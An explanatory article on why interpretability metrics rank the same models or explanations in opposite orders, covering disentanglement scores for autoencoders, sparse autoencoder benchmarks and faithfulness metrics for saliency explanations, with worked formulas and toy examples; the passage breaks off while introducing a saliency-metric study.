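# When interpretability metrics disagree about which model is more interpretable

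## What is being ranked, and what it means for two metrics to disagree

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer et al., 2020) scored two image models for disentanglement on two metrics. A model is disentangled to the degree that its internal representation keeps separate factors of the data, such as an object's colour and size, in separate dimensions. The first model scored higher on the mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33), and the second scored higher on DCI Disentanglement (0.94 against 0.77).

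A higher number is better on both metrics, so they rank the two models in opposite order. This is a rank reversal, and researchers have documented others in several parts of interpretability research. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. The paper treats interpretability as a fallback for goals that nobody can fully specify. For example, no one can list every scenario in which a self-driving car might fail, but someone who can follow the car's reasoning may be able to judge whether it is sound.

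In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected the units of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). By mid-2024, automatic methods were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. There were too many features to check by eye, so researchers rely on metrics, which are fixed procedures that turn a model, a representation, an explanation or a feature into a number. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) describes progress on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, as a series of small comparisons in which researchers use these scores to argue for each new variant, and later work builds on whichever variant won.

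### Models, representations, explanations and features

Researchers apply the word "interpretable" to four kinds of thing. The oldest use is for whole models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compare sixteen methods, including linear regression and decision trees, on 216 tabular datasets, mainly by predictive performance. They use structural counts as proxies for interpretability, such as the size of a tree or the sparsity of a linear model (how few inputs it relies on). They do not use these counts to rank a tree against an equation, because they see no objective common scale for the two.

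Other papers rank representations. A representation is the list of numbers a model computes internally from an input, and a latent is one learned dimension of a representation. Two tools for learning representations come up often in disputes over metrics.

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data, usually images, into a short list of latents and rebuilds the data from them. Its encoder turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latents z, and its decoder turns a sample from that distribution back into an image. Training maximises E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)). The first term rises as the decoder rebuilds the original more accurately. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a simple fixed one, p(z), in which the latents are independent of each other. The two models in the opening example, FactorVAE and DIP-VAE-I, are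 variants that add further penalties for dependence between latents, in the hope that each latent will encode one factor of the data. Researchers score these models on datasets whose true factors they already know.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained on the activations of an already trained network, now usually a language model. Single neurons in such networks often respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. An SAE is meant to undo this by rewriting each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic form, in which the encoder computes h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero,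 and the decoder computes x̂ = W_D h + b_D. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the squared term is the reconstruction error and the λ term pushes most entries of h to zero. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 4,000 to 65,000 entries, called latents, of which researchers typically want between 20 and 200 active at once. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so these latents can't be checked against a ground truth.

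Some metrics score explanations of a single output, such as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that would most change an image classifier's answer if altered. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) calls these explanations local, as opposed to semi-local ones, which cover a class of images, and global ones, which cover the model's whole decision logic. Other metrics score one feature at a time. The best known is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages that activate an SAE latent and writes a description of it. A language model then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

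A result about one of these kinds of object may not hold for another, even when the two are as closely related as features and the representation they make up. When Karvonen and colleagues enlarged their SAEs from 4,000 latents to 65,000, automated interpretability scores generally rose for every design, but most designs got worse at isolating a concept in a small group of latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a larger dictionary splits one concept into many narrow latents, which makes each latent easy to describe but the whole concept harder to find. The large dictionaries would therefore rank above the small ones if judged by their features, but might well rank below them if judged as representations.

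Evaluating a feature also differs from evaluating an explanation. Shi and colleagues point out that a verbal description can fit a feature well even if the network doesn't use that feature, so agreement about the description doesn't show whether an explanation that cites the feature as a cause is correct. Aggregation can also hide a disagreement. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, score a whole SAE using tests on 1,000 of its latents. If such a score is an average, two metrics could order the latents inside every SAE quite differently and still rank the SAEs the same way. And disagreement about which saliency map best explains one rejected loan application doesn't show whether the bank's model is easier to understand than a rival's.

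### What the scores are supposed to measure

In social science, a construct is the property a score is meant to measure. Anxiety is a construct, and an anxiety questionnaire is a metric. The constructs in interpretability research include interpretability itself, disentanglement, and faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does.

A metric can be unreliable, invalid, or both. Reliability is how consistent a metric's results are when only arbitrary details change, such as the random seed or the sample of text. When people do the scoring, it includes inter-rater reliability, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as the consistency of the scoring process. Validity is how well the metric measures the construct. A metric can be reliable without being valid. Chanin observes that an arbitrary but repeatable function of an SAE's latents would pass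 any test of repeatability. Counting the letter "e" in a latent's description would give a perfectly stable number, but it wouldn't measure interpretability.

Developers have mostly reported how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity. This metric is sensible, but it can improve without the SAE becoming more interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues note that an SAE of infinite size could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per input. Such an SAE would be a lookup table and give no insight into the model.

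Validity is harder to check than reliability because it takes evidence from outside the metric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) sets out several kinds of evidence, following earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach. Content validity means that the metric captures every relevant aspect of the construct, and predictive validity means that its scores predict other things that should follow from the construct. Convergent validity means that the scores correlate with other measurements of the same construct, so rank reversals are evidence against it. Rank reversals don't show which metric is faulty, though. Both metrics may be noisy and would then sometimes disagree even if they measured the same thing, or each may be a good measure of something different.

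In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) gave the classic argument for taking that last possibility seriously. Lipton argued that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept" and divided it into several properties. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but in 2016 there was no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton distinguished these properties from post-hoc explanations, such as saliency maps or a list of similar past cases, which may be useful without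 showing how the model works.

Lipton then examined the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. The claim holds for algorithmic transparency, but a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be less simulatable than a compact neural network. Which model is more decomposable depends on the inputs, because linear models often need heavily engineered ones to match a network's accuracy, and a weight on such an input means little. Even a weight on a plain input can mislead. For example, vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the model also includes old age. So the ranking of two models can change with the definition, even without measurement error. Lipton concluded that any claim about interpretability must first specify a definition. The argument is conceptual and rests on examples rather than experiments, but its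 categories are still used. Billa and colleagues sort their sixteen methods by simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

Doshi-Velez and Kim approached the same confusion by asking what kind of test stands behind a claim. Their division has three parts, ordered by distance from real use:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts the explanation into a real task with the people who do that task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether they do it better. An important baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.
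- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with lay people. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A formula, such as a count of the inputs a model uses, stands in for the quality of the explanation.

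The formulas are easy to compute, and Doshi-Velez and Kim thought they were most appropriate for classes of models already validated in experiments with people. They also doubted that a proxy suited to one type of model would suit another, and asked how to compare a model that is sparse in features with one that is sparse in prototypes (stored typical examples). They proposed using results from each level of evaluation to guide the others, with real tasks determining which simplified tasks to run and which formulas to trust.

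That has happened less than they hoped. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers rarely use application-grounded evaluation because it is slow and specific to each application. Wan and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and found that they agree the lack of unified evaluation metrics is a challenge. The mutual information gap, DCI Disentanglement and SAE reconstruction error are all functionally grounded. The automated interpretability score is harder to classify because it takes a human-grounded task, predicting behaviour from an explanation, and has a language model do it instead of a person. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, it is still a proxy and needs to be checked against people like any other.

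### Putting a number on agreement

A rank reversal concerns one pair of candidates. Researchers summarise agreement over a whole set with rank correlation, which runs from −1 for exactly opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n candidates and no ties, Spearman's version equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. Kendall's version scores each pair of candidates +1 if the two metrics order it the same way and −1 if they order it oppositely, then averages the scores over all pairs.

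Suppose two metrics, X and Y, rank four models.

| Model | Rank by X | Rank by Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's coefficient is 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15) = 0.6. Of the six pairs of models, X and Y order four the same way and reverse two, A with B and C with D, so Kendall's coefficient is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Someone choosing a single model cares only about which is best, and that is A by one metric and B by the other, even though both coefficients are positive and 0.6 looks like fair agreement. Metrics can also agree on the best model when the coefficients are lower. If Y had ranked the four models 1, 4, 3, 2, the coefficients would have dropped to 0.2 and 0, with A at the top of both lists.

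An advantage of Kendall's coefficient, τ, is that it can be converted into the share of pairs whose order is reversed, which is (1 − τ)/2 when there are no ties. Wang and colleagues used it on 90 SAEs to compare automated interpretability with a steering score, which rates how well a latent can push a model's text toward a concept while keeping the text fluent and on task. They found τ ≈ 0.298 over 4,005 pairs of SAEs, which the paper fairly describes as a weakly positive relationship. Ignoring ties, the two scores ranked about 35 percent of the pairs, or some 1,400, in opposite order.

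The coefficient also depends on which candidates are compared. In that study, τ was 0.54 among the 15 sparsest SAEs and −0.22 among the 15 with about 520 active latents, though with so few SAEs the negative value could easily be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues measured steering with the latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions, the overall association fell to about zero.

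Chanin found that agreement among the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, also depends on how much the SAEs differ. The average Spearman correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four SAEs with deliberately very different designs, but 0.08 for SAEs that differed in a single setting. Developers usually need the metrics to distinguish close variants like these.

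## Disentanglement scores that rank the same image models differently

The FactorVAE and the DIP-VAE-I from the opening example were both trained on Shapes3D, a set of synthetic images that each show one object in a coloured room. Locatello and colleagues compared the two by eye, changing one latent at a time and decoding the result. The models looked about equally disentangled. If anything, the DIP-VAE-I was slightly better, because one of the FactorVAE's latents didn't keep the object's shape quite constant. But the FactorVAE scored twice as high as the DIP-VAE-I on the mutual information gap (MIG) and clearly lower on DCI Disentanglement.

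Random error in the scoring is unlikely to cause the disagreement. When Locatello and colleagues computed each metric twice from 10,000 images, the two runs gave much the same rankings of the models, though the rankings were far less stable with only 100 images. The disagreement therefore has to come from what the metrics compute.

### How the two scores work

Both metrics need labels for the true factors of every image, and both have two steps. The first fills in a table R, with a row for each of the K factors and a column for each latent. The entry Rₖⱼ estimates how informative latent j is about factor k.

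For MIG, the entry is the mutual information between the latent and the factor, which measures how much knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the factor. Dividing by the factor's entropy scales the entry so that 1 means the latent determines the factor completely. For DCI Disentanglement, researchers train a model to predict each factor from all the latents together, and the entry is the importance of latent j to that model. Locatello and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees.

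The second step reduces the table to one number. MIG works along the rows:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ (highest entry in row k − second-highest entry in row k)

DCI Disentanglement works down the columns. It rescales each column to add up to 1, giving shares pₖⱼ, and then computes

Dⱼ = 1 + Σₖ pₖⱼ log_K pₖⱼ

DCI Disentanglement = Σⱼ ρⱼ Dⱼ

Dⱼ is 1 if latent j is informative about only one factor and 0 if it is equally informative about all of them. The weight ρⱼ is column j's share of the table's total, so latents that carry little information get little weight.

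To see how the two metrics can rank models differently, suppose two models each have three latents, the data have two factors (colour and size), and both metrics use the same table.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, colour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model A, size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model B, colour | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Model B, size | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

In model A, two latents are equally informative about colour, so the colour row has a gap of 0. The size row has a gap of 1, so MIG, the mean of the two gaps, is 0.5. Every column has only one entry above zero, so every latent has a D of 1, and DCI Disentanglement is 1.

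In model B, latent 1 holds nearly all the information about both colour and size. Each row has a gap of 0.8, so MIG is 0.8. But latent 1 is equally informative about the two factors, so its D is 0, and it accounts for 1.8 of the table's total of 2. The other two latents each have a D of 1 but a weight of only 0.05, so DCI Disentanglement is 0.1.

MIG drops when one factor is spread over several latents, and DCI Disentanglement drops when several factors share a latent. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation compact if each factor sits in one latent and modular if each latent holds one factor. By these definitions, Model A is modular but not compact, and Model B is close to compact but not at all modular.

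Two other metrics also score rows, as MIG does. The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) takes the same gap as MIG, but each entry in its table measures how well a linear model predicts a factor from one latent alone. DCI Completeness, the compactness score that comes with DCI, applies the entropy formula to rows. It puts model B ahead of model A, as MIG does, but only by 0.70 to 0.68.

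The Modularity score, like DCI Disentanglement, is computed column by column. For each latent, it divides the sum of the squares of all entries except the largest by (K − 1) times the square of the largest entry, then subtracts the result from 1. The final score is the unweighted average over latents. Model A scores 1 again, but model B scores 0.67, compared with 0.1 on DCI Disentanglement, even though both metrics target the same property. Model B scores higher on Modularity because the unweighted average counts its two nearly empty latents as heavily as the one that holds almost everything.

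### Seven metrics on 14,000 models

Locatello and colleagues picked their pair of models for its disagreement, so it doesn't show how common such disagreements are. The pair came from an experiment in which they trained more than 14,000 models, covering six kinds of variational autoencoder, eight datasets, six strengths of the extra penalty and 50 random seeds for each combination. All the models had the same architecture and ten latents. Four datasets were versions of dSprites, which shows simple flat shapes: the original, one with random colours, one with a noisy background and one with background patches from Munch's *The Scream*. The others were Shapes3D, Cars3D, SmallNORB and MPI3D, a set of real photographs of a robotic arm.

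They scored every model on seven metrics: MIG, SAP, Modularity, DCI Disentanglement and three that involve intervening on the factors. To compute the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, which share their names with two of the models, they held one factor fixed while varying the rest, then tested how accurately a simple classifier could identify the fixed factor from the latents. The interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how far the latents for one factor move when other factors change.

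How well the metrics agreed depended on the dataset. On dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, the metrics' rankings correlated strongly, except for Modularity's and, to some extent, IRS's. On the other five datasets, the correlations were mild. BetaVAE agreed especially well with FactorVAE, as did MIG with DCI Disentanglement. The reversal in the opening example therefore comes from two metrics that agree more than most pairs do.

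It is odd that IRS agrees only weakly with the other metrics. In theory, if the factors are independent, checking that a latent stays constant when its factor is fixed should be equivalent to checking that no other latent changes when only that factor changes. Locatello and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from how IRS is computed rather than from the property it is meant to measure.

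They also tested how much the disagreement matters when choosing a model. They picked the training settings that scored best on one metric, trained a new model with them, and compared it with a model trained with randomly chosen settings. When the comparison used the same metric and dataset, the chosen settings did at least as well in 81.9% of trials. This fell to 62.1% with a different metric on the same dataset, and to 52.7%, barely above chance, when both the metric and the dataset were different.

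Conclusions about how much the choice of method matters depend just as much on the metric. On average, the kind of autoencoder explained 37% of the variation in scores. Adding the strength of the penalty brought this to 59%, and the remainder was due to the random seed. But these shares differed widely between metrics. On Cars3D, the kind of autoencoder explained 78% of the variation in IRS and 1% of the variation in the BetaVAE score.

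### Changing only the estimate

The first version of the study, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), reported much the same correlations from over 12,000 models but was more reassuring about the metrics. It concluded that all the metrics except Modularity appeared to be correlated, to a degree that varied by dataset. A year later, Locatello and colleagues concluded that the metrics measure different notions of disentanglement, which are generally correlated in practice but aren't equivalent.

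MIG and DCI Disentanglement differ both in how they fill in the table and in how they reduce it to a number, so comparing their final scores can't show which step caused a disagreement. In the later version, Locatello and colleagues separated the two steps. They filled in each model's table in three ways, using importance in boosted trees, mutual information, and the accuracy of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) that sees one latent at a time. They then applied every metric's formula to every table.

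When computed from the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI Completeness always ranked the models similarly, as one would expect, since all three work along the rows. DCI Disentanglement agreed less with MIG and SAP. But when each metric used its usual table, MIG had agreed more with DCI Disentanglement than with SAP, so the choice of table had partly hidden the difference in what the formulas measure. The linear classifier's table differed from the others in having a long tail of middling entries, which the researchers attributed to spurious correlations and problems fitting the classifiers.

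Next they kept the formula fixed and changed the table. This generally changed the order of the models, to a degree that depended on the dataset. The MIG and SAP formulas were less affected than those for Modularity and DCI Disentanglement. The choice of table could also change which factors appeared most entangled. For one model trained on Shapes3D, the boosted trees indicated the object's colour and size, while mutual information indicated the viewing angle and the wall colour.

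Two teams could both report "DCI Disentanglement" and rank the same models differently, without either making a mistake, because they used different predictors. In one test, Carbonneau and colleagues copied each factor into two latents, which is perfectly modular but not compact. With a random forest as the predictor, DCI's compactness score was 0.7. With lasso, a linear regression that pushes unneeded weights to zero, it was 1.0, because lasso used one copy and ignored the other. With lasso, DCI also scored a representation made of pure noise above 0.3 for both modularity and compactness.

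Metrics often agree partly because of which models people train. A model scores well on both kinds of metric if every factor has its own latent, and badly on both if all the factors are mixed across all the latents. The metrics disagree only on models in between, like the made-up models A and B, and these were unevenly represented in the experiment. Carbonneau and colleagues add that the number of latents also matters. If there are exactly as many latents as factors and the model represents every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness. With spare latents, the two can differ more.

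They saw the effect of this in 36 autoencoders of a single type that differed in penalty strength and in number of latents, from 2 to 64. On both Cars3D and SmallNORB, many pairs of metrics agreed only weakly on how to rank the 36 models, and some pairs tended to rank them in opposite orders. This happened even between metrics meant to measure the same property.

### Reviews that recommend different metrics

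The disagreements would matter less if one metric were clearly sound, because researchers could use that one. Reviewers who have looked for such a metric have reached different conclusions.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, asked whether each metric gives a high score to every representation with the property it reflects, and a low score to every representation without it. Of the five metrics they tested, only MIG passed both checks. Their counterexamples for the others are small enough to check by hand:

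- With 11 factors and 11 latents, suppose each latent has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. DCI Disentanglement is only 0.6, because ten small leaks add up to a lot of entropy.
- With two factors, suppose one latent captures the first factor perfectly and the other latent captures almost nothing. DCI Disentanglement is 0.957, because the weak latent has hardly any weight.
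- If each latent is simply its own factor raised to the 15th power, the representation is perfectly separated, but SAP is 0.32, because a linear model fits such a curve badly.

Locatello and colleagues recommended the DCI formula, ideally computed on both the boosted-tree table and the mutual information table. Carbonneau and colleagues also chose DCI, with a random forest as the predictor, and called it the best all-round option even though it requires a lot of computation.

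Much of this disagreement is about whether compactness is worth having. Sepliarskaia and colleagues judged MIG by how well it measures compactness, and they wanted a metric to cover both compactness and modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that modularity matters more in practice. An angle stored as one number jumps from 2π back to 0 at the end of a full turn, so a good representation may well store its sine and cosine in two latents. When Carbonneau and colleagues built such a representation, MIG was 0.0 and DCI's modularity score with a random forest was 1.0. The lighting in a photograph and the identity of a speaker are each made up of many simpler factors, so there is little reason to expect either to fit in one latent.

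That argument is convincing for composite factors. It is weaker for someone who wants to change an object's size by adjusting a single latent variable, for whom a low MIG is a useful warning. The two camps want different things from a representation, and analyzing the formulas further won't settle which they should want.

A metric that predicts how well a representation serves some purpose is arguably the right one for that purpose. Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the factors from each model's latents. On the dSprites datasets, and to some degree on Shapes3D, higher scores went with higher accuracy for every metric except Modularity. The relationship was weaker or absent on other datasets, such as Cars3D. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because some of the metrics may partly measure how much information the latents hold, however it is arranged.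 The researchers also found no conclusive evidence that disentangled models need fewer examples to learn from, as many people had assumed. They cite work on fairness and abstract visual reasoning that found benefits, but only for certain notions of disentanglement, including the one behind DCI.

### Stress tests with hand-built encoders

With a trained model, nobody knows exactly how the factors relate to the latents, so it is hard to say which of two conflicting scores is wrong. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by drawing random values for the factors and computing the latents from them with a formula they chose, instead of training a model. Because they knew exactly how each "encoder" treated the factors, any wrong score had to come from the metric.

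A metric is misspecified when the data or the encoder break an assumption built into it. Unlike noise, the resulting error doesn't go away with more data. It can be a false positive, which is a high score for an encoder that hasn't separated the factors, or a false negative, which is a low score for one that has recovered them as well as the researcher requires.

Their main target was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, one pairs each factor with a different latent so that the correlations are as strong as possible, ignoring their signs, and takes the average:

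MCC = (1/K) max over pairings Σₖ |corr(factor k, its latent)|

MCC is popular in research on identifiability, the study of when a model is guaranteed to recover the true factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Joshi and colleagues found 62 papers on this subject in major conferences and journals between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, another nine used R² (the share of each factor's variance that a linear model can predict from all the latents), and only two used DCI.

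#### Correlated factors

In real images factors often occur together, as a fruit's type and colour do. Take three factors, the second and third of which have a correlation of ρ. An encoder copies the first factor faithfully, but its other two latents both equal the sum of the second and third, so it can't tell those two apart. Joshi and colleagues show that its score is

MCC = (1/3)(1 + 2√((1 + ρ)/2))

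The same encoder has an MCC of 0.80 when ρ is 0 and 0.98 when ρ is 0.9. In experiments with less extreme mixing, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that still mixed every factor.

One possible defense of MCC here is that if two factors nearly always move together, their sum predicts each of them well in that data. But the sum stops being a good predictor once the factors no longer move together, and most people who want disentangled latents want them to keep working when that happens.

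Correlated data can raise MCC for a bad encoder, but it can also lower other metrics for a good one. For an encoder that separates the factors perfectly, MIG fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation between factors rose from 0 to 0.99. This happens because a latent that tracks one factor also becomes informative about the others, which narrows the gap that MIG measures.

DCI Disentanglement was close to zero for encoders that mixed the factors even moderately. Joshi and colleagues count this as a false negative, since the mixing lost no information and a linear map could undo it. That criticism seems harsh, because the metric is meant to give low scores for mixing. Their more practical complaint is that the score doesn't distinguish such an encoder from one that has lost the factors altogether.

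#### Dropped factors

The next test used encoders that copied some factors perfectly and left out the rest. MCC was 1.0 even for an encoder that kept one factor out of ten, because MCC scores only the factors matched to an encoder output. R² fell roughly in line with the share of factors kept, as it should.

The paper contains a proof that DCI Disentanglement tends to 1 however many factors are missing, because a factor that no latent predicts has no weight. But in one of its experiments, the score declines steadily as factors drop out. This may be because software for boosted trees usually rescales the importances for each factor to add up to 1, so a factor that can't be predicted still adds a row of noise to the importance table. If so, whether a missing factor lowers the score depends on a default setting.

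An encoder can also leave out a factor without losing information. If one factor is the cube of another, an encoder needs only one of them, and both R² and DCI Disentanglement stayed near 1 when the redundant one was missing. When a factor depended jointly on two others, no metric in the study accounted for the redundancy, and the regression-based metrics gave lower scores to encoders that had lost no information.

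#### More latents than factors

Here MCC and DCI Disentanglement failed on different encoders. In one encoder design, each factor had its own group of latents, and each latent in the group responded to one slice of the factor's range. Every factor could be fully recovered, and no two factors shared a latent. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two latents per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it pairs each factor with one latent and no single latent captured the factor's full range. DCI Disentanglement correctly stayed near 1.

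In another design, every latent blended all the factors, so DCI Disentanglement should have been low. It was about 0.42 with 1.5 latents per factor, but it rose to about 0.80 with ten, although the factors were just as mixed. Someone comparing a small model with a large one could easily mistake this rise for better disentanglement.

#### A random encoder

The last test used latents that were pure noise, so every metric should have been near zero. R² was, but MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples and as many latents as factors, and DCI Disentanglement rose moderately in some settings. With n samples, a true correlation of zero typically measures about 1/√n in size, and MCC takes the largest of many such chance correlations. Joshi and colleagues estimate that with m latents to choose from, the result is roughly √(2 log m / n) or more.

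They conclude that MCC is unreliable whenever m/n is above about 0.1, and warn that studies of language models often far exceed this. Their formula doesn't quite support a rule based on the ratio alone. At a ratio of about 0.5, it gives 0.48 for 10 latents and 20 samples but only 0.05 for 4,096 latents and 8,192 samples. For 4,096 latents and 400 samples it gives about 0.2, which is still too large to ignore. They also recommend computing every metric on a random encoder of the same size and reporting that score next to the real one, which doesn't require a threshold.

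R² did best overall, but it can't replace the other metrics. It gives a high score to any linear mixture of the factors, so it measures whether the information is present but not whether the model has separated it. It also did badly on one design with extra nonlinear latents.

The tests don't show how often these failures happen with trained models, which Joshi and colleagues leave to future work. Most of the failures also don't explain the reversals in the large 2020 experiment, because its datasets had independent factors and its scores came from 10,000 images for ten latents. Those conditions were fairly favourable, and the stress tests show further ways the metrics can disagree when conditions are worse.

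### When nobody knows the true factors

Joshi and colleagues' checklist for choosing a metric includes finding out whether the factors are independent or correlated. Some checks are easy, because all of these metrics need labelled factors, and anyone who can compute them can also check whether the labels correlate, count the latents and samples, and run a random encoder for comparison.

The labels may not cover every factor, though. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect representation of eight factors and scored it against fewer and fewer of them. Most metrics correctly stayed the same, but the Modularity score and IRS changed even though the representation had not. Outside synthetic data, some factors will almost always be unlabelled, and no one can check how those relate to the labelled ones.

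A dataset may also have more than one correct list of factors. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that one can describe a set of rectangles by length and width or equally well by width and diagonal. A model with one latent for length and one for width is perfectly disentangled under the first description but not the second.

Locatello and colleagues prove that one can't tell from the images alone which list is right. If the true factors are independent, one can rescale each of them to follow a bell curve, so that together they form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud leaves its shape unchanged, so undoing the rescaling afterwards gives a new set of factors with exactly the same distribution as the old set, but each new factor depends on all of the old ones. Both sets can generate exactly the same images, so a model that learned only from the images and is disentangled for one set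 must be entangled for the other.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a method could still succeed on real images if they have some helpful structure. Users would then need a way to tell that it had succeeded. Locatello and colleagues tried several scores that don't need labels, such as reconstruction error, and found none that reliably picked out the disentangled models. Choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another worked little better than chance. Judged by the same metric, the chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 59.6% of trials.

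Language models have no list of true features, so researchers can run checks like these only on artificial data with features they planted themselves, as some tests of SAE metrics do. The list of factors is fixed for such data, but in other settings even experts might not agree on one. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that recovers temperature and current has therefore captured everything. Its R² score would be perfect against a list of those two quantities but lower against a list of all four, because voltage is the product of current and resistance, which a linear model can't fully predict. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right list depends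 on what the representation is for and can't be determined from the representation itself.

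## Faithfulness metrics that prefer opposite explanations of one decision

Two of the most popular metrics for explanations of a single decision can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order, even when the model is simple enough to write in one line. Metrics of this kind are all meant to measure faithfulness. They need only the model, which a researcher can query as often as necessary, whereas disentanglement metrics need a list of true factors that experts can disagree about.

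### Three formulas and a reversal

These explanations usually take one of two forms. An attribution scores the importance of every input feature, such as a word, a pixel or an entry on a loan application. A rationale only selects a set of important features. Researchers often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping the k features with the highest scores.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate the problem with three common metrics. Let s(x) be the model's score for the answer it gave on input x, such as that answer's probability. Infidelity applies to attributions:

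infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a random change to the input. The product φ·I is the drop in score that the attributions predict for that change, and s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

The other two metrics apply to a rationale R:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency is the loss when only the rationale remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss when only the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Researchers often average each metric over several rationale lengths, such as the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

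Suppose a model adds 0.6 to its score if at least one of features a and b is present, and 0.4 if feature c is present. All three are present, so the score is 1. One explanation names a as the important feature, and another names c.

| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
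| {c} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks {a} first and comprehensiveness ranks {c} first. Both rankings are correct about the model. Keeping only a preserves more of the score than keeping only c, but removing a does not lower the score because b can compensate for it.

The reversal depends on the overlap between a and b. Without such interactions between features, the score would be a sum of separate contributions. The score from a rationale alone would then equal the drop in score from removing it, so the two metrics would always agree. Merging a and b into one feature makes this model's score such a sum, and both metrics then rank the merged feature above c. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* applies this idea to larger models by dividing the input into groups, such as patches of pixels.

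Infidelity can rank the same two attributions in opposite orders, depending on which random change it uses. For example, one attribution gives a, b and c the values (0, 0, 0.4), and another gives them (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the change removes one feature at a time, the first predicts every drop exactly and has an infidelity of 0, while the second has 0.06. If the change always removes a and b together, the model's score drops by 0.6. The first attribution predicts no drop, so its infidelity is 0.36, and the second predicts 0.6, so its infidelity is 0.

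Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the metrics rank two explanations in opposite order. They prove that this holds for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their proof uses three attributions for one input to a small model with four yes-or-no features.

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
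|---|---|---|---|
| First attribution | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second attribution | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third attribution | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one metric. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't strange. But the proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often metrics disagree about the networks people train.

### Saliency maps and an edge detector

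Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and used four saliency methods to explain its answers on all 10,000 test images. For comparison, they added maps from an edge detector. An edge detector traces outlines in a photograph without using the network, so a good faithfulness metric should rank its maps last.

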